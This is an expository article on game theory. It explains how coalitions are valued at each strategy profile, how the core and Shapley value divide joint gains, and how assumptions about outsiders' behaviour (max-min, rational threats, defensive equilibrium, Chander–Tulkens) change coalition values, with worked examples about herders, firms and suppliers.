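# Coalition value at a strategy profile: modelling externalities and the "1+1>2" effect of cooperation

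## Strategic games, coalitions and the division of joint gains

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, dates the field to 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and divides it into two branches. In the non-cooperative branch the actors are individuals, who can reach an agreement only if keeping it suits each of them. In the cooperative branch the actors are groups, and theorists start from what each group can obtain and work out how its members will, or should, divide it.

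Many situations call for both branches of game theory. Herders who share a pasture decide separately how many animals to keep, but they can also meet, agree on limits and share the proceeds. One way to model this is to assign a value v(S,x) to every group S at every combination of strategies x. The strategies come from non-cooperative theory and the rules for sharing from cooperative theory.

### A game on a shared pasture

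A strategic game consists of a set N of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff f_i(x) for each player i at each strategy profile x. A strategy profile specifies one strategy for each player.

Suppose two herders keep sheep on the same pasture, and each can either limit their flock or overgraze. This is a two-person version of the tragedy of the commons, the problem of overused common land that the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. Payoffs are in money, with herder 1's first in each cell.

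| | Herder 2 restrains | Herder 2 overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **Herder 1 restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **Herder 1 overgrazes** | 12, 0 | 5, 5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a profile at which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. In symbols, x is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i,

f_i(x) ≥ f_i(y) for every profile y that differs from x only in player i's strategy.

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced the equilibrium point, a strategy profile that "counters" itself, meaning that each player's strategy earns the highest payoff available against the others' strategies.

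The grazing game's only equilibrium is the profile at which both herders overgraze. If one of them switched to restraint alone, that herder's payoff would fall from 5 to 0. At each of the other three profiles, a herder can gain by switching to overgrazing. When both restrain, either one can raise their payoff from 10 to 12, and when only one overgrazes, the other can raise their payoff from 0 to 5.

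A shorter argument gives the same answer. Overgrazing gives a herder a higher payoff whatever the other does: 12 instead of 10 if the other restrains, and 5 instead of 0 if the other overgrazes. In the terms of *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951), overgrazing dominates restraint, and no equilibrium can contain a dominated strategy. This also holds for mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities, so neither herder ever restrains in equilibrium.

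The herders' payoffs total 10 at the equilibrium, half of the 20 that joint restraint would bring. Both can see this from the table, but neither controls the other's flock. Promising restraint does not help either, because a herder still gains 2 by breaking the promise if the other keeps theirs.

### What a coalition is worth

The herders need someone to enforce the promise, and enforcement turns a strategic game into a cooperative one. Nash described a cooperative game as one with players, strategies and payoffs, in which the players can also communicate and form coalitions that an umpire enforces. With an umpire or a court, the herders can sign a contract to show restraint and receive a joint payoff of 20.

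A coalition S is any non-empty group of players, including a single player, and the grand coalition N contains all players. Two players can form three coalitions, three players can form seven, and n players can form 2ⁿ − 1.

To treat the herders' 20 as one sum, one has to assume that they can share it in any way they like. This is transferable utility: payoffs come in a unit, usually money, that players can hand to one another one for one. A coalition worth v(S) can then give its members any payoffs a_i that satisfy

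Σ a_i ≤ v(S), summing over the members i of S.

According to Kalai's *Games in Coalitional Form* (2007), the assumption of transferable utility is accurate when each player's utility is the value they put on the outcome plus the money they hold, and when everyone has enough money to make the transfers. An example in Manea's *Cooperative Games* (2017) meets neither condition. Two people each own one unit of a good, and consuming c units gives either of them a utility of √c. If each consumes their own unit, their utilities add up to 2. If one gives their unit to the other, the utilities are √2 and 0, which add up to about 1.41. The total depends on how they share the good, so no single number describes what the pair has to divide. Nash thought it unnecessarily restrictive to assume transferability, and preferred to include any transfers in the game itself.

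With transferable utility, a characteristic function v can describe a cooperative game. It gives every coalition S one number v(S), the total that its members can obtain by themselves, and sets v(∅) = 0 for the empty group. The description need not include strategies. In an example from Kalai, three towns, here called A, B and C, need water purification plants. Separate plants would cost 20, 30 and 50 million dollars. A joint plant would cost 40 million for A and B, 60 million for A and C, 80 million for B and C, and 80 million for all three. The value of a coalition is the amount it saves by building together. A town alone saves nothing, A and B save 10 million, A and C save 10 million, B and C save nothing, and all three save 20 million.

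Two properties of characteristic functions matter for what follows. A game is superadditive if two separate groups are worth at least as much merged:

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all coalitions S and T with no member in common.

The condition holds whenever a merged group could act exactly as its two parts did before. In *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, Ray considers it a good assumption in many but not all cases, and names matching models as a possible exception.

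Convexity is stronger, and covers groups that overlap:

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all coalitions S and T.

In a convex game, a player adds at least as much to a large group as to any smaller group inside it. Town A adds 10 when it joins B, and 20 when it joins B and C. The same is true of the other towns, so the towns' game is convex.

Superadditivity and convexity coincide for two players but can differ for three, as a family of games in Ray illustrates. Each player alone is worth 0, each pair 10, and all three together b. The game is superadditive when b is at least 10. For the overlapping pairs {1,2} and {1,3}, convexity requires b + 0 ≥ 10 + 10, so b must be at least 20. At b = 16 the game is superadditive but not convex, because the second player to join adds 10 and the third adds only 6.

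### The core and the Shapley value

If each herder alone can count on the equilibrium payoff and the two together can enforce restraint, their game has v(1) = 5, v(2) = 5 and v(N) = 20. How should they split the 20?

One answer is to look for splits that nobody would walk away from. The core is the set of divisions of v(N) under which no coalition could do better on its own:

Σ a_i = v(N) over all players, and Σ a_i ≥ v(S) over the members of every coalition S.

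For the two-player game this means a_1 + a_2 = 20 with a_1 ≥ 5 and a_2 ≥ 5, so the core runs from (5, 15) to (15, 5). A split of 4 and 16 lies outside it, because player 1 would rather leave and take 5. The core's main weakness as a prediction is that it can be very large, and here every split between the two end points is equally acceptable.

The core can also be empty. In the three-player family above, a core division has to give every pair at least 10. Adding the three conditions counts each player twice, so 2b ≥ 30 and b must be at least 15. If b = 12, merging is worthwhile, but no division is in the core. An equal split gives each player 4, so any two players get 8 together when they could get 10, and giving one pair more leaves another pair with less.

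The Shapley value always exists and always gives one division. Imagine the players arriving one at a time in random order, each of them collecting whatever they add to the value of those already present. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all orders of arrival:

φ_i(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S without player i, including the empty one, n is the number of players and |S| the number in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

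In the two-player game there are two orders. If player 1 comes first, player 1 collects 5 and player 2 adds 15. If player 2 comes first, the amounts are the other way round. The averages are 10 and 10. For any two players the calculation reduces to

φ_1 = v(1) + ½ [ v(N) − v(1) − v(2) ],

so each gets what they could have alone plus half of the gain from joining. Here that is 5 + ½ · 10. Manea notes that with two players this is also the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without a deal.

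The three towns can arrive in six orders. Town A arrives first in two of them and adds nothing, second in two and adds 10 each time, and last in two and adds 20 each time, for an average of 10. The same calculation gives 5 each to B and C. A pays 10 million of the 80 million bill, B pays 25 million and C pays 45 million.

Lloyd Shapley derived the formula in 1953 from four axioms. The payments must add up to v(N). Players who contribute the same to every coalition must receive the same. A player who contributes nothing to any coalition must receive nothing. If a game is the sum of two others, each player's payment in it must be the sum of their payments in those two. This last axiom, additivity, is convenient for calculation but the hardest to defend. Serrano gives it less normative weight than the rest, and Manea objects that players facing the combined game may behave in ways that neither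 part would produce separately. H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that one can replace the last two axioms with the requirement that a player's payment depend only on that player's own contributions. The Shapley value is still the only division that qualifies.

A fair division may not be stable. With b = 12, the Shapley value pays each of the three players 4, but any two of them could do better by leaving. This conflict does not arise in a convex game, where the amounts that players collect in any single order of arrival form a division in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions over all orders, and an average of core divisions is also in the core.

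### One number for each coalition

Everything so far takes the characteristic function as given. This is harmless for the towns, because the cost of a plant for A and B does not depend on whether C builds one. Serrano states the underlying assumption that players outside a coalition cannot prevent it from reaching the payoffs the function lists for it. Maskin (2016), in *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics?*, suggests that this assumption may be why economists make so little use of cooperative theory. When unions bargain with management, companies compete or nations trade, what one group earns depends on what the others do. Economists call this an externality, and a characteristic function excludes it by assumption.

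The herders impose externalities on one another. The grand coalition has no outsiders, so its best total, 20, is a natural choice for v(N). But herder 1 alone earns 0, 5, 10 or 12 depending on the strategy profile, and the 5 used above is only one of these options. Choosing another leads to a different division of the same 20.

| Source of the solo values | v(1), v(2) | Core | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
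| Both overgraze | 5, 5 | 5 to 15 for each herder | 10, 10 |
| Both restrain | 10, 10 | only 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Only herder 2 overgrazes | 0, 12 | 0 to 8 for herder 1, the rest for herder 2 | 4, 16 |
| Each expects to overgraze alone | 12, 12 | empty | 10, 10 |

In the last row, each herder's 12 appears in the payoff table, but the two 12s come from different strategy profiles and cannot occur together. A characteristic function that uses both values gives the herders a total of 24 acting separately, so superadditivity fails and an agreement that would double both herders' equilibrium payoffs appears unstable. The function assigns only one number to each coalition, but a herder's earnings depend partly on a flock that someone else controls.

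## Giving each coalition a value at each strategy profile

One way around this is to keep all of herder 1's possible earnings and record the strategy profile at which each occurs. *The Allocation of Interests and The Maximization of Each Player's Benenfits* (Xiang, Luo and Yang, 2025) does this for strategic games in general by turning a strategic game into a family of cooperative games, one for each profile.

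### From payoffs to coalition values

The construction starts from the payoff sum. For a coalition S and a profile x,

u(S,x) = Σ f_i(x), summing over the members i of S.

For a fixed x, u assigns each coalition one number, with u(∅,x) = 0, so u(·,x) is an ordinary characteristic function. The grazing game has four strategy profiles, so it yields four cooperative games.

| Profile x | u({1},x) | u({2},x) | u({1,2},x) |
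|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Only herder 2 overgrazes | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Only herder 1 overgrazes | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Both overgraze | 5 | 5 | 10 |

All the values in a row come from the same profile, so the two solo payoffs of 12 no longer appear side by side. The profile also specifies what herder 2 does, so there is no need to guess how herder 2 would behave if the two failed to agree. Methods that give a coalition a single number need such a guess. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for instance, assumed that outsiders would do a coalition as much harm as they could.

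Writing a strategic game as payoff sums is not new. Fiestras-Janeiro, García-Jurado and colleagues (2024), in *On benefits of cooperation under strategic power*, point out that every finite strategic game can take this form. Xiang and colleagues add a further term:

v(S,x) = u(S,x) + δ(S,x), with δ(S,x) ≥ 0.

The term δ(S,x) is the amount that coalition S receives at x beyond its members' payoffs, which Xiang and colleagues call the "1 + 1 > 2" effect of cooperation. They list several possible sources, including collaborative effects, government subsidies, and savings on costs such as logistics and warehousing when the firms in a supply chain form a coalition. Because δ is a single total, it does not separate savings that the members achieve themselves from government subsidies.

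Suppose two herders who both show restraint can share one shepherd, which saves them 6. Then δ({1,2},x) = 6 at that profile, and the pair's value rises from 20 to 26. Each herder alone is still worth 10. δ can differ at other profiles. If both overgraze, for example, one shepherd may be unable to watch all the animals, and δ is zero.

The model can also include a subset X^C of the strategy profiles that players agree to stay within. Xiang and colleagues call this the collaboration set. Their main example is OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, which restricts its members' prices or production. They also mention governments that intervene in prices and production capacity.

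Unlike δ, which adds money to outcomes, an agreed set removes some of them. If the herders rule out overgrazing, only one profile remains, with a total of 20, and neither herder has a choice left. The agreement alone then determines the outcome, and someone has to enforce it.

A production quota limits each player's own choices and is easy to interpret, but other agreed sets of profiles are not. If the herders allow only the profiles at which both restrain or both overgraze, a herder considering switching alone has no permitted profile to switch to, so there is nothing to compare in the test for a Nash equilibrium. Xiang and colleagues define a solution only for the full set of profiles.

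### When the added term is zero

If δ is zero for every coalition at x, then v equals u and the cooperative game at x is additive:

u(S ∪ T, x) = u(S,x) + u(T,x) for all coalitions S and T with no member in common.

Merging two coalitions does not change their total value, so u(N,x) is the sum of all the f_i(x). In the core, a_i ≥ f_i(x) for every player, and the a_i add up to u(N,x). If one player received more than f_i(x), another would have to receive less, so every player gets exactly f_i(x). This division also gives each larger coalition exactly its value, so the core consists of the single point f(x).

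The Shapley value is the same point. When player i joins a group S, the group's value rises by

u(S ∪ {i}, x) − u(S,x) = f_i(x),

whoever is already there. Player i adds the same amount in every order of arrival, so the average is also f_i(x).

At the profile where both herders overgraze, the only division in the core is 5 each. The earlier range from (5, 15) to (15, 5) arose because the solo values came from one profile and the total of 20 from another. If only herder 1 overgrazes, the only division in the core is (12, 0). Herder 1 could give some of the 12 to herder 2, but the total would stay the same and herder 1 would have no reason to do it.

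Without δ, cooperation can raise the total only by moving the players to a different profile. The herders gain 10 by going from joint overgrazing to joint restraint, but this coordination gain does not appear in the cooperative game at either profile, because each of those games leaves nothing to share beyond the payoffs. The shared shepherd, by contrast, creates a surplus of 6 at the restrained profile itself, where the solo values are 10 each and the joint value is 26. The core there runs from (10, 16) to (16, 10), and the Shapley value gives each herder 13.

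A coalition's payoff can include the coordination gain without an added term if its members choose their strategies together. In Chen's *Cooperative Games with Agreements Self-Implemented*, the players sort themselves into coalitions. Each coalition picks its members' strategies to maximise their joint payoff, and the coalitions play a Nash equilibrium against one another. A coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' payoffs at that equilibrium. Applied to the pasture, this gives 5 to each herder if they stay apart and 20 to the pair if they join, the same values as in the first two-player game above. Chen uses one profile for each way of grouping the players, whereas Xiang and colleagues keep all the profiles and let the individual players choose among them.

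### Biform games

A family of cooperative games does not determine which of them the players will end up in. To model this, Xiang and colleagues draw on *Biform Games* (Brandenburger and Stuart, 2004), which was intended as a formal model of business strategy. Companies decide whether to enter a market, how much capacity to build or where to position a product, and these decisions shape the competition that follows. In a biform game, the players first choose strategies separately, and the resulting profile fixes a cooperative game whose value they then divide. They choose their strategies based on the share they expect to get. Economists who study the ownership of firms had already used two-stage models of this kind, notably Grossman and Hart (1986) and Hart and Moore (1990).

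A biform game consists of a set of strategies for each player, a characteristic function for each strategy profile, and a number α_i between 0 and 1 for each player, called the confidence index. The modeller specifies the coalition values directly and need not start from individual payoffs. Brandenburger and Stuart note that ordinary strategic games correspond one to one to the biform games in which, at every profile, the cooperative game is superadditive and the grand coalition is worth only the sum of what its members are worth alone. The construction of Xiang and colleagues therefore gives back the original strategic game, in longer notation, when δ is zero everywhere.

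Brandenburger and Stuart use the core for the division, because they want to describe free competition, in which anyone can bargain with anyone and nobody has a special right to set prices. The core may leave a player with a range of possible payoffs. Let m_i(x) be the lowest payoff that player i gets anywhere in the core at x, and M_i(x) the highest. The player then values the profile at

α_i M_i(x) + (1 − α_i) m_i(x).

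As a player's index rises from 0 to 1, the player expects to win a larger share of what competition leaves open. These values become the payoffs of a strategic game, which one can analyse by, for example, looking for Nash equilibria.

### A supplier that pays to strengthen the weaker firm

One of their examples concerns a supplier who can make one unit of an input at a cost of 1 dollar. Two firms each need the input to make one unit of a product. There are many buyers, who would pay 9 dollars for firm 1's product and 3 dollars for firm 2's. Before any bargaining, the supplier can spend 1 dollar on a branding campaign that puts the supplier's logo on the finished product. The campaign raises what buyers would pay for firm 2's product to 7 dollars but doesn't change what they would pay for firm 1's.

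Without the campaign, the most valuable use of the input is to sell it to firm 1, which creates 9 − 1 = 8 dollars. Firm 2 would pay up to 3 for the input, so the supplier gets at least 3 − 1 = 2. Firm 2 gets nothing. The supplier and firm 1 bargain over the other 6, none of which competition guarantees to firm 1.

With the campaign, the input still goes to firm 1, and the total falls to 7 because of the cost of branding. But firm 2 would now pay up to 7, so the supplier can count on 7 − 1 − 1 = 5, and only the split of the remaining 2 dollars is undecided.

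| | Total value | Supplier gets | Firm 1 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 8 | 2 to 8 | 0 to 6 |
| Campaign | 7 | 5 to 7 | 0 to 2 |

A supplier with confidence index α pays for the campaign if

7α + 5(1 − α) > 8α + 2(1 − α),

which simplifies to α < 3/4. A supplier who expects to split the open amount evenly, with α = 1/2, compares 6 with 5 and goes ahead. Only a very confident bargainer would save the dollar. The campaign produces nothing of value to the group as a whole. It pays because it makes firm 2 a stronger rival for the input. Firm 2 would not pay for it, since it would still lose the input to firm 1.

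Brandenburger and Stuart have in mind the "Intel Inside" campaign, in which the chipmaker Intel paid part of computer makers' advertising costs if they used its logo. Intel had spent 500 million dollars on it by 1993. IBM and Compaq dropped out in 1994, and Brandenburger and Stuart suggest that a strong firm like IBM may have left to undermine the campaign.

Only the supplier makes a decision here, but in another of their examples two firms do. Each firm can sell two units at no cost, and there are three buyers, who would pay 4 dollars for the current product and 7 for a new one. Bringing out the new product costs a firm 5 dollars. If only one firm does so, it earns the 3-dollar difference on each of its two units, which leaves 1 dollar after the cost. If both do so, they have four units for three buyers, competition drives the price to zero, and each firm loses 5 dollars. If neither does,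 both earn nothing. The core is a single point at every profile, so the confidence indices do not affect the payoffs. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, and exactly one firm innovates in each.

In both examples a coalition can be worth much more than its members are worth separately, but we can still write its value as u plus δ. Let f_i(x) be what player i is worth alone at x, and let δ(S,x) be the rest of the coalition's value. The supplier alone is worth 0 without the campaign and −1 with it. The coalition of the supplier, firm 1 and one buyer is worth 8 without the campaign and 7 with it, so δ is 8 in both cases. The same step works for any biform game in which no coalition is worth less than its members separately. Writing v(S,x) = u(S,x) + δ(S,x) therefore adds little to the biform model mathematically, but it is useful in practice because a modeller who already has a strategic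 game with payoffs can keep those payoffs and specify only what cooperation adds.

### An allocation rule in place of the core and the index

The larger change is in how players value the game they end up in. Each player's confidence index is a private opinion, and different players' opinions need not be consistent. Suppose the supplier and firm 1 both have an index of 3/4 and there is no campaign. The supplier expects 2 + ¾ · 6 = 6.50 dollars and firm 1 expects 4.50, although the total is only 8. Brandenburger and Stuart accept this as an ordinary disagreement, but at least one of the two will get less than they expected.

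Cappelli and Chatain (2021), in *Generalized Biform Games*, object, among other things, that the index depends only on the two ends of a player's range. Suppose a maker of operating systems, a hardware maker and a software developer can create a value of 3 together and nothing without all three. In the core, each of them can get anything from 0 to 3. If a second, identical hardware maker enters, competition drives the payoffs of both hardware makers to zero, and the other two players have 3 to share between them. Their ranges are still 0 to 3, so with an unchanged index they value the new situation no more highly than the old one. Yet the operating system maker's average payoff over the core rises from 1 to 1.50. Cappelli and Chatain propose giving this average its own weight, alongside the best and worst cases.

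Another objection is that Brandenburger and Stuart assume the core is nonempty, when it may be empty. In an example from Cappelli and Chatain, three players are worth nothing alone, the pairs are worth 7, 6 and 8, and all three together are worth 10. A core division must give each pair at least its value, which requires a total of at least (7 + 6 + 8)/2 = 10.5. Requiring δ to be nonnegative does not exclude such a game, since all its values could come from δ.

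Xiang and colleagues avoid these difficulties by dropping both the core and the index. They use an allocation rule, fixed in advance, that divides the grand coalition's value at every profile:

a_1(x) + … + a_n(x) = v(N,x).

In their account, the rule usually comes from a formal contract or long practice in an industry. The payment a_i(x) replaces the original payoff f_i(x), and a solution of the biform game is a Nash equilibrium of the strategic game with these new payoffs. The two rules they discuss most are equal division, a_i(x) = v(N,x)/n, and the Shapley value of the game at x. Both rules give each player exactly one payment at every profile, even where the core is empty, and the payments always add up to v(N,x).

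Parts of this approach have precedents. Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues describe Ui's 2000 model, in which each player's payoff at a strategy profile is their Shapley value in the cooperative game defined at that profile, but outsiders' strategies do not affect a coalition's value. They also describe Platkowski's 2016 work, which adds up the players' individual payoffs and redistributes the sum using a solution from cooperative game theory. Xiang and colleagues combine this kind of redistribution with the added term δ and leave the choice of redistribution rule open.

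A fixed rule can fail to reflect competition that the core does reflect. In the example with two identical hardware makers, the Shapley value gives each of them 0.25, because in some orders of arrival each joins after the other necessary players but before its rival. The remaining players could still create the full 3 without one of the hardware makers, so they have a reason to exclude it and keep its 0.25. The rule holds only if a contract or convention binds them to it.

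The rule the players agree on for dividing value can also determine whether they create it at all. Brandenburger and Stuart describe an upstream firm that must invest 4 dollars before it can trade with a downstream firm. The trade is worth 7. After the investment, the upstream firm alone is worth −4, the downstream firm alone is worth 0, and the two together are worth 3. In the core the upstream firm gets between −4 and 3, so it invests only if its confidence index is above 4/7. If the firms agree to divide their joint value equally, the upstream firm can expect 1.50 and will invest. If they agree on the Shapley value, it can expect −4 + ½ · 7 = −0.50 and will not invest.

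## Allowing for what outsiders do

A single value for each coalition, unlike v(S,x), rests on a guess about the outsiders' strategies. Players bargaining over how to divide a payoff want to know what each group would get if the talks failed, which depends on how everyone else would respond. Theorists have made several assumptions about that response.

### Three firms in one market

Suppose three firms sell the same product and have no costs. Each chooses its output without seeing the others' choices, and the price is 12 minus total output. If output exceeds 12 the price is negative, and the firms pay to get rid of the surplus. Firm i earns

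f_i(x) = q_i · (12 − q_1 − q_2 − q_3).

If a firm's rivals produce R in total, its most profitable output is (12 − R)/2, and the price is then also (12 − R)/2. When all three firms act separately, in the game's Nash equilibrium each produces 3, the price is 3 and each earns 9. If two firms merge, the merged pair and the remaining firm each produce 4, the price is 4 and each side earns 16. If all three merge, they produce 6 at a price of 6 and earn 36.

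*Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (Casajus, Funaki and Huettner, 2025) gives a general formula for what each group earns when equally efficient firms form m independent groups. Each group earns (A − c)²/(m + 1)², where A is the price at which demand falls to zero and c is the cost per unit. With A = 12 and c = 0, three groups earn 9 each, two earn 16 each, and one earns 36.

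The assumptions about outsiders affect only the values of one-firm and two-firm coalitions, since v(N) is 36 in every case. In the formulas below, O is the set of players outside S, and a profile x = (x_S, x_O) consists of the members' strategies x_S and the outsiders' strategies x_O. As before, u(S,x) is the sum of the members' payoffs.

### Assuming the worst

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a coalition the amount it could guarantee itself whatever the outsiders did. There are two versions, depending on who commits first:

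v_maxmin(S) = max over x_S of [ min over x_O of u(S, (x_S, x_O)) ]

v_minmax(S) = min over x_O of [ max over x_S of u(S, (x_S, x_O)) ]

In the max-min value, the coalition commits to its strategies and the outsiders reply with whatever hurts it most. In the min-max value, the outsiders commit first, so the coalition does at least as well as under max-min. Narahari (2012), in *Coalitional Games*, gives an example with three players who each choose A or B. The table shows player 1's payoffs against the joint choices of players 2 and 3.

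| | 2 and 3 choose A, A | B, A | A, B | B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 1 | −4 | 3 | −6 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 2 | −5 | 2 | −2 |

If player 1 commits first, B is the safer choice and guarantees −5. If players 2 and 3 commit first, they do the most harm by choosing B and A respectively, and player 1 then gets −4 by choosing A. If both sides can randomise, the two values are both −4.4, which player 1 secures by choosing A with probability 3/5.

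In the market, both versions give a lone firm a value of 0. The other firms can together produce 12 units, which leaves it no way to make a profit, and it can always avoid a loss by producing nothing. A pair facing one hostile firm also has a value of 0, for the same reasons. With values of 0 for each firm, 0 for each pair and 36 for all three firms, the core contains every division of the 36 that has no negative payment, including the one that gives everything to firm 1.

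Firms that flood a market also ruin their own sales. Narahari, following the game theorist Roger Myerson, explains why the assumption can still make sense. While all the players negotiate over v(N), the outsiders can commit to an attack that they would carry out only if S broke off the talks. They do not expect to have to attack, but the threat may induce S to accept a smaller share.

Xiang and colleagues find this approach illogical. In a Nash equilibrium, a player makes the best reply to what the others actually do, so the player earns at least the min-max value, which assumes the others do whatever is worst for that player. Taking cooperation into account therefore lowers the amount a player can count on, from 9 to 0 in the market. They add that the equilibrium payoff is always strictly higher than the min-max value outside zero-sum games, but this is wrong for their own grazing example.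 If herder 2 overgrazes, herder 1 can still get 5, which is also the equilibrium payoff.

*Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Chan, 2024) points out that worst-case values also cannot represent externalities, because a coalition's guaranteed payoff is by definition the same whatever outsiders do.

### Threats that hurt both sides

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, illustrate another weakness of worst-case values with a two-player game.

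| | Player 2 plays Left | Player 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays Up** | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| **Player 1 plays Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 can secure 1 by playing Up. Player 2 can secure only 0, because player 1 might play Down. Together they can get 6, so the Shapley value is 3.5 for player 1 and 2.5 for player 2. Now suppose that the payoffs for Down and Left become −1 and 0, so that player 1 does worse by carrying out the threat. The worst-case values are still 1, 0 and 6, so the division does not change. The method assumes that player 1 plays Up to protect their own payoff when it calculates player 1's value, and Down to damage player 2's payoff when it calculates player 2's value, although player 1 can play only one of them.

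Nash proposed a remedy for two players in 1953, and John Harsanyi extended it to larger groups in 1963. Each side chooses one threat and judges it by the difference between the two sides' payoffs. The threats x_S* and x_O* satisfy

x_S* maximises u(S, (x_S, x_O*)) − u(O, (x_S, x_O*)),

x_O* maximises u(O, (x_S*, x_O)) − u(S, (x_S*, x_O)).

The rational-threat values are the payoffs the two sides would get if both carried out their threats: v_H(S) = u(S,x*) and v_H(O) = u(O,x*). In the original game, player 1 threatens Down, both values are 0, and each player gets 3. If Down lowers player 1's payoff by one unit, the values are −1 and 0, and player 1 gets 2.5 while player 2 gets 3.5.

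In the market, a firm that threatens to produce 6 against rivals who produce b earns (12 − 6 − b)(6 − b) = (6 − b)² more than they do, and this difference is never negative. The same reasoning applies to the rivals, so both sides threaten 6, the price would be zero, and a firm or a pair is worth 0. This matches the worst case because the two sides are equally efficient. Suppose instead that there are only two firms and firm 2 has a cost of 2 per unit. The worst-case values are still 0, so the Shapley value gives each firm 18, half the monopoly profit of 36. Under rational threats, firm 1 threatens 6 units and firm 2 threatens 5. The price would be 1, and the firms would earn 6 and −5. Firm 1 then gets 23.50 and firm 2 gets 12.50, because a price war costs firm 2 more.

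Kohlberg and Neyman define a coalition's threat power as the largest lead over the outsiders that it can guarantee:

D(S) = max over x_S of [ min over x_O of ( u(S,x) − u(O,x) ) ], with randomised joint strategies allowed.

A player's share is then the average of D(S) over all coalitions of size k that include the player, averaged again over every k from 1 to n. In the three-firm market, D is 0 for any one or two firms and 36 for all three, so each firm gets (0 + 0 + 36)/3 = 12. Kohlberg and Neyman prove that no other division satisfies their five axioms, one of which requires that everyone gets zero if there is no surplus and no group can threaten another effectively. In Myerson's earlier model for many players, from *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games*, every set of players chooses a joint threat, and a fixed rule turns all the threats into a settlement.

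### Outsiders who look after themselves

In what Myerson calls a defensive equilibrium, nobody sets out to do harm. The coalition and the outsiders act as two players, and each maximises its own total:

x_S* maximises u(S, (x_S, x_O*)),

x_O* maximises u(O, (x_S*, x_O)).

The values are v_M(S) = u(S,x*) and v_M(O) = u(O,x*). In the market, one firm competes against a merged pair, and each side is worth 16. Superadditivity fails because two single firms are worth 32 in total but only 16 merged. Narahari warns that both defensive equilibrium and rational threats can violate superadditivity, whereas the min-max value with randomised joint strategies never does.

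In Xiang and colleagues' printed definitions of rational threats and defensive equilibrium, one sum runs over all players N when it should run over S. Read literally, their definition of rational threats gives a single firm in the market a value of 9 instead of 0, and their definition of defensive equilibrium gives it 0 instead of 16. The slip does not affect their own model, which uses neither value.

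The two sides may also have several equilibria with different payoffs. *Characteristic Function of Maxmax Defensive-Equilibrium Representation for TU-Games with Strategies* (2023) proposes taking the equilibria that are best for the outsiders and, from these, the one that is best for the coalition. In one example, two players can get 18 together and have two equilibria when they act separately. Player 1 gets 4 in the equilibrium that player 2 prefers, and player 2 gets 5 in the one that player 1 prefers. The solo values are therefore 4 and 5, and player 1 gets between 4 and 13 in the core. With max-min values, which are 0 for both players, the range would be 0 to 18.

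Atay and Trudeau (2024), in *Optimistic and Pessimistic Approaches for Cooperative Games*, likewise assume that outsiders maximise their own joint benefit, but they let either the group or the outsiders move first. In their model, other people's actions affect what a group can do but do not directly affect what it earns. Suppose two people need a machine that serves one of them per period, and each period until they have been served costs the first person 3 and the second person 1. The first person's cost is 3 if served first and 6 if served last, and the second person's is 1 or 2. The cheapest order serves the first person first, for a total of 5, which the two then divide. If nobody may pay more than their cost when served last, the first person pays between 3 and 6. If nobody may pay less than their cost when served first, the first person pays between 3 and 4. Atay and Trudeau prove that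 when other people's actions can only narrow a group's options, the second condition always implies the first and some division satisfies both.

Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens developed another rule in the 1990s for negotiations over pollution. The members of S maximise their joint payoff, and each outsider acts alone:

x_S* maximises u(S, (x_S, x_O*)),

and each outsider j chooses the strategy that maximises f_j, given everyone else's strategies in x*.

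The value is v_CT(S) = u(S,x*). The literature often labels the max-min, min-max and Chander–Tulkens values alpha, beta and gamma. Chander (2010) proves in *Cores of games with positive externalities* that each is at least as large as the one before it. Gamma is at least as large as beta because S makes its best reply in both cases, and the strategies that outsiders choose for their own benefit cannot hurt S more than the most harmful ones. Under the gamma value, a lone firm in the market faces two separate rivals and is worth 9, and a pair is worth 16.

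| What the outsiders do | One firm | Two firms | All three | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much harm as possible | 0 | 0 | 36 | any division with no negative payment |
| Make rational threats | 0 | 0 | 36 | any division with no negative payment |
| Act singly | 9 | 16 | 36 | any division that gives each firm at least 9 |
| Merge, as in a defensive equilibrium | 16 | 16 | 36 | empty |

Suppose three firms agree to share the monopoly profit of 36 equally. If a firm that leaves expects its former partners to split up, each firm must get at least 9. Any two firms then get at least 18, so the condition for pairs holds automatically, and a single firm can get at most 18. Equal shares of 12 meet these conditions, so the agreement is stable. If a firm that leaves expects its former partners to stay together, each firm must get at least 16. This would take a total of 48, which is more than the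 monopoly profit, so the agreement is unstable.

### Would the outsiders stay together?

Chander defends the assumption that outsiders split up, starting from an example in Maskin's 2003 work. Three players, a, b and c, can produce a public good worth 24 if they all take part. Players a and b alone can produce 12, a and c 13, and b and c 14. Anyone who stays out while the other two cooperate gets a benefit of 9 without contributing. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets 0.

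In Maskin's model, the players arrive one after another and can commit to staying out. Suppose a arrives first and stays out. To win c over, b has to pay slightly more than 4, because a could offer c up to 13 − 9 = 4. The payoffs are then about 9 for a, 10 for b and 4 for c, which add up to 23, 1 less than the possible 24. But to bring everyone in, a would have had to pay 10 to b and 9 to c, and would have kept only 5.

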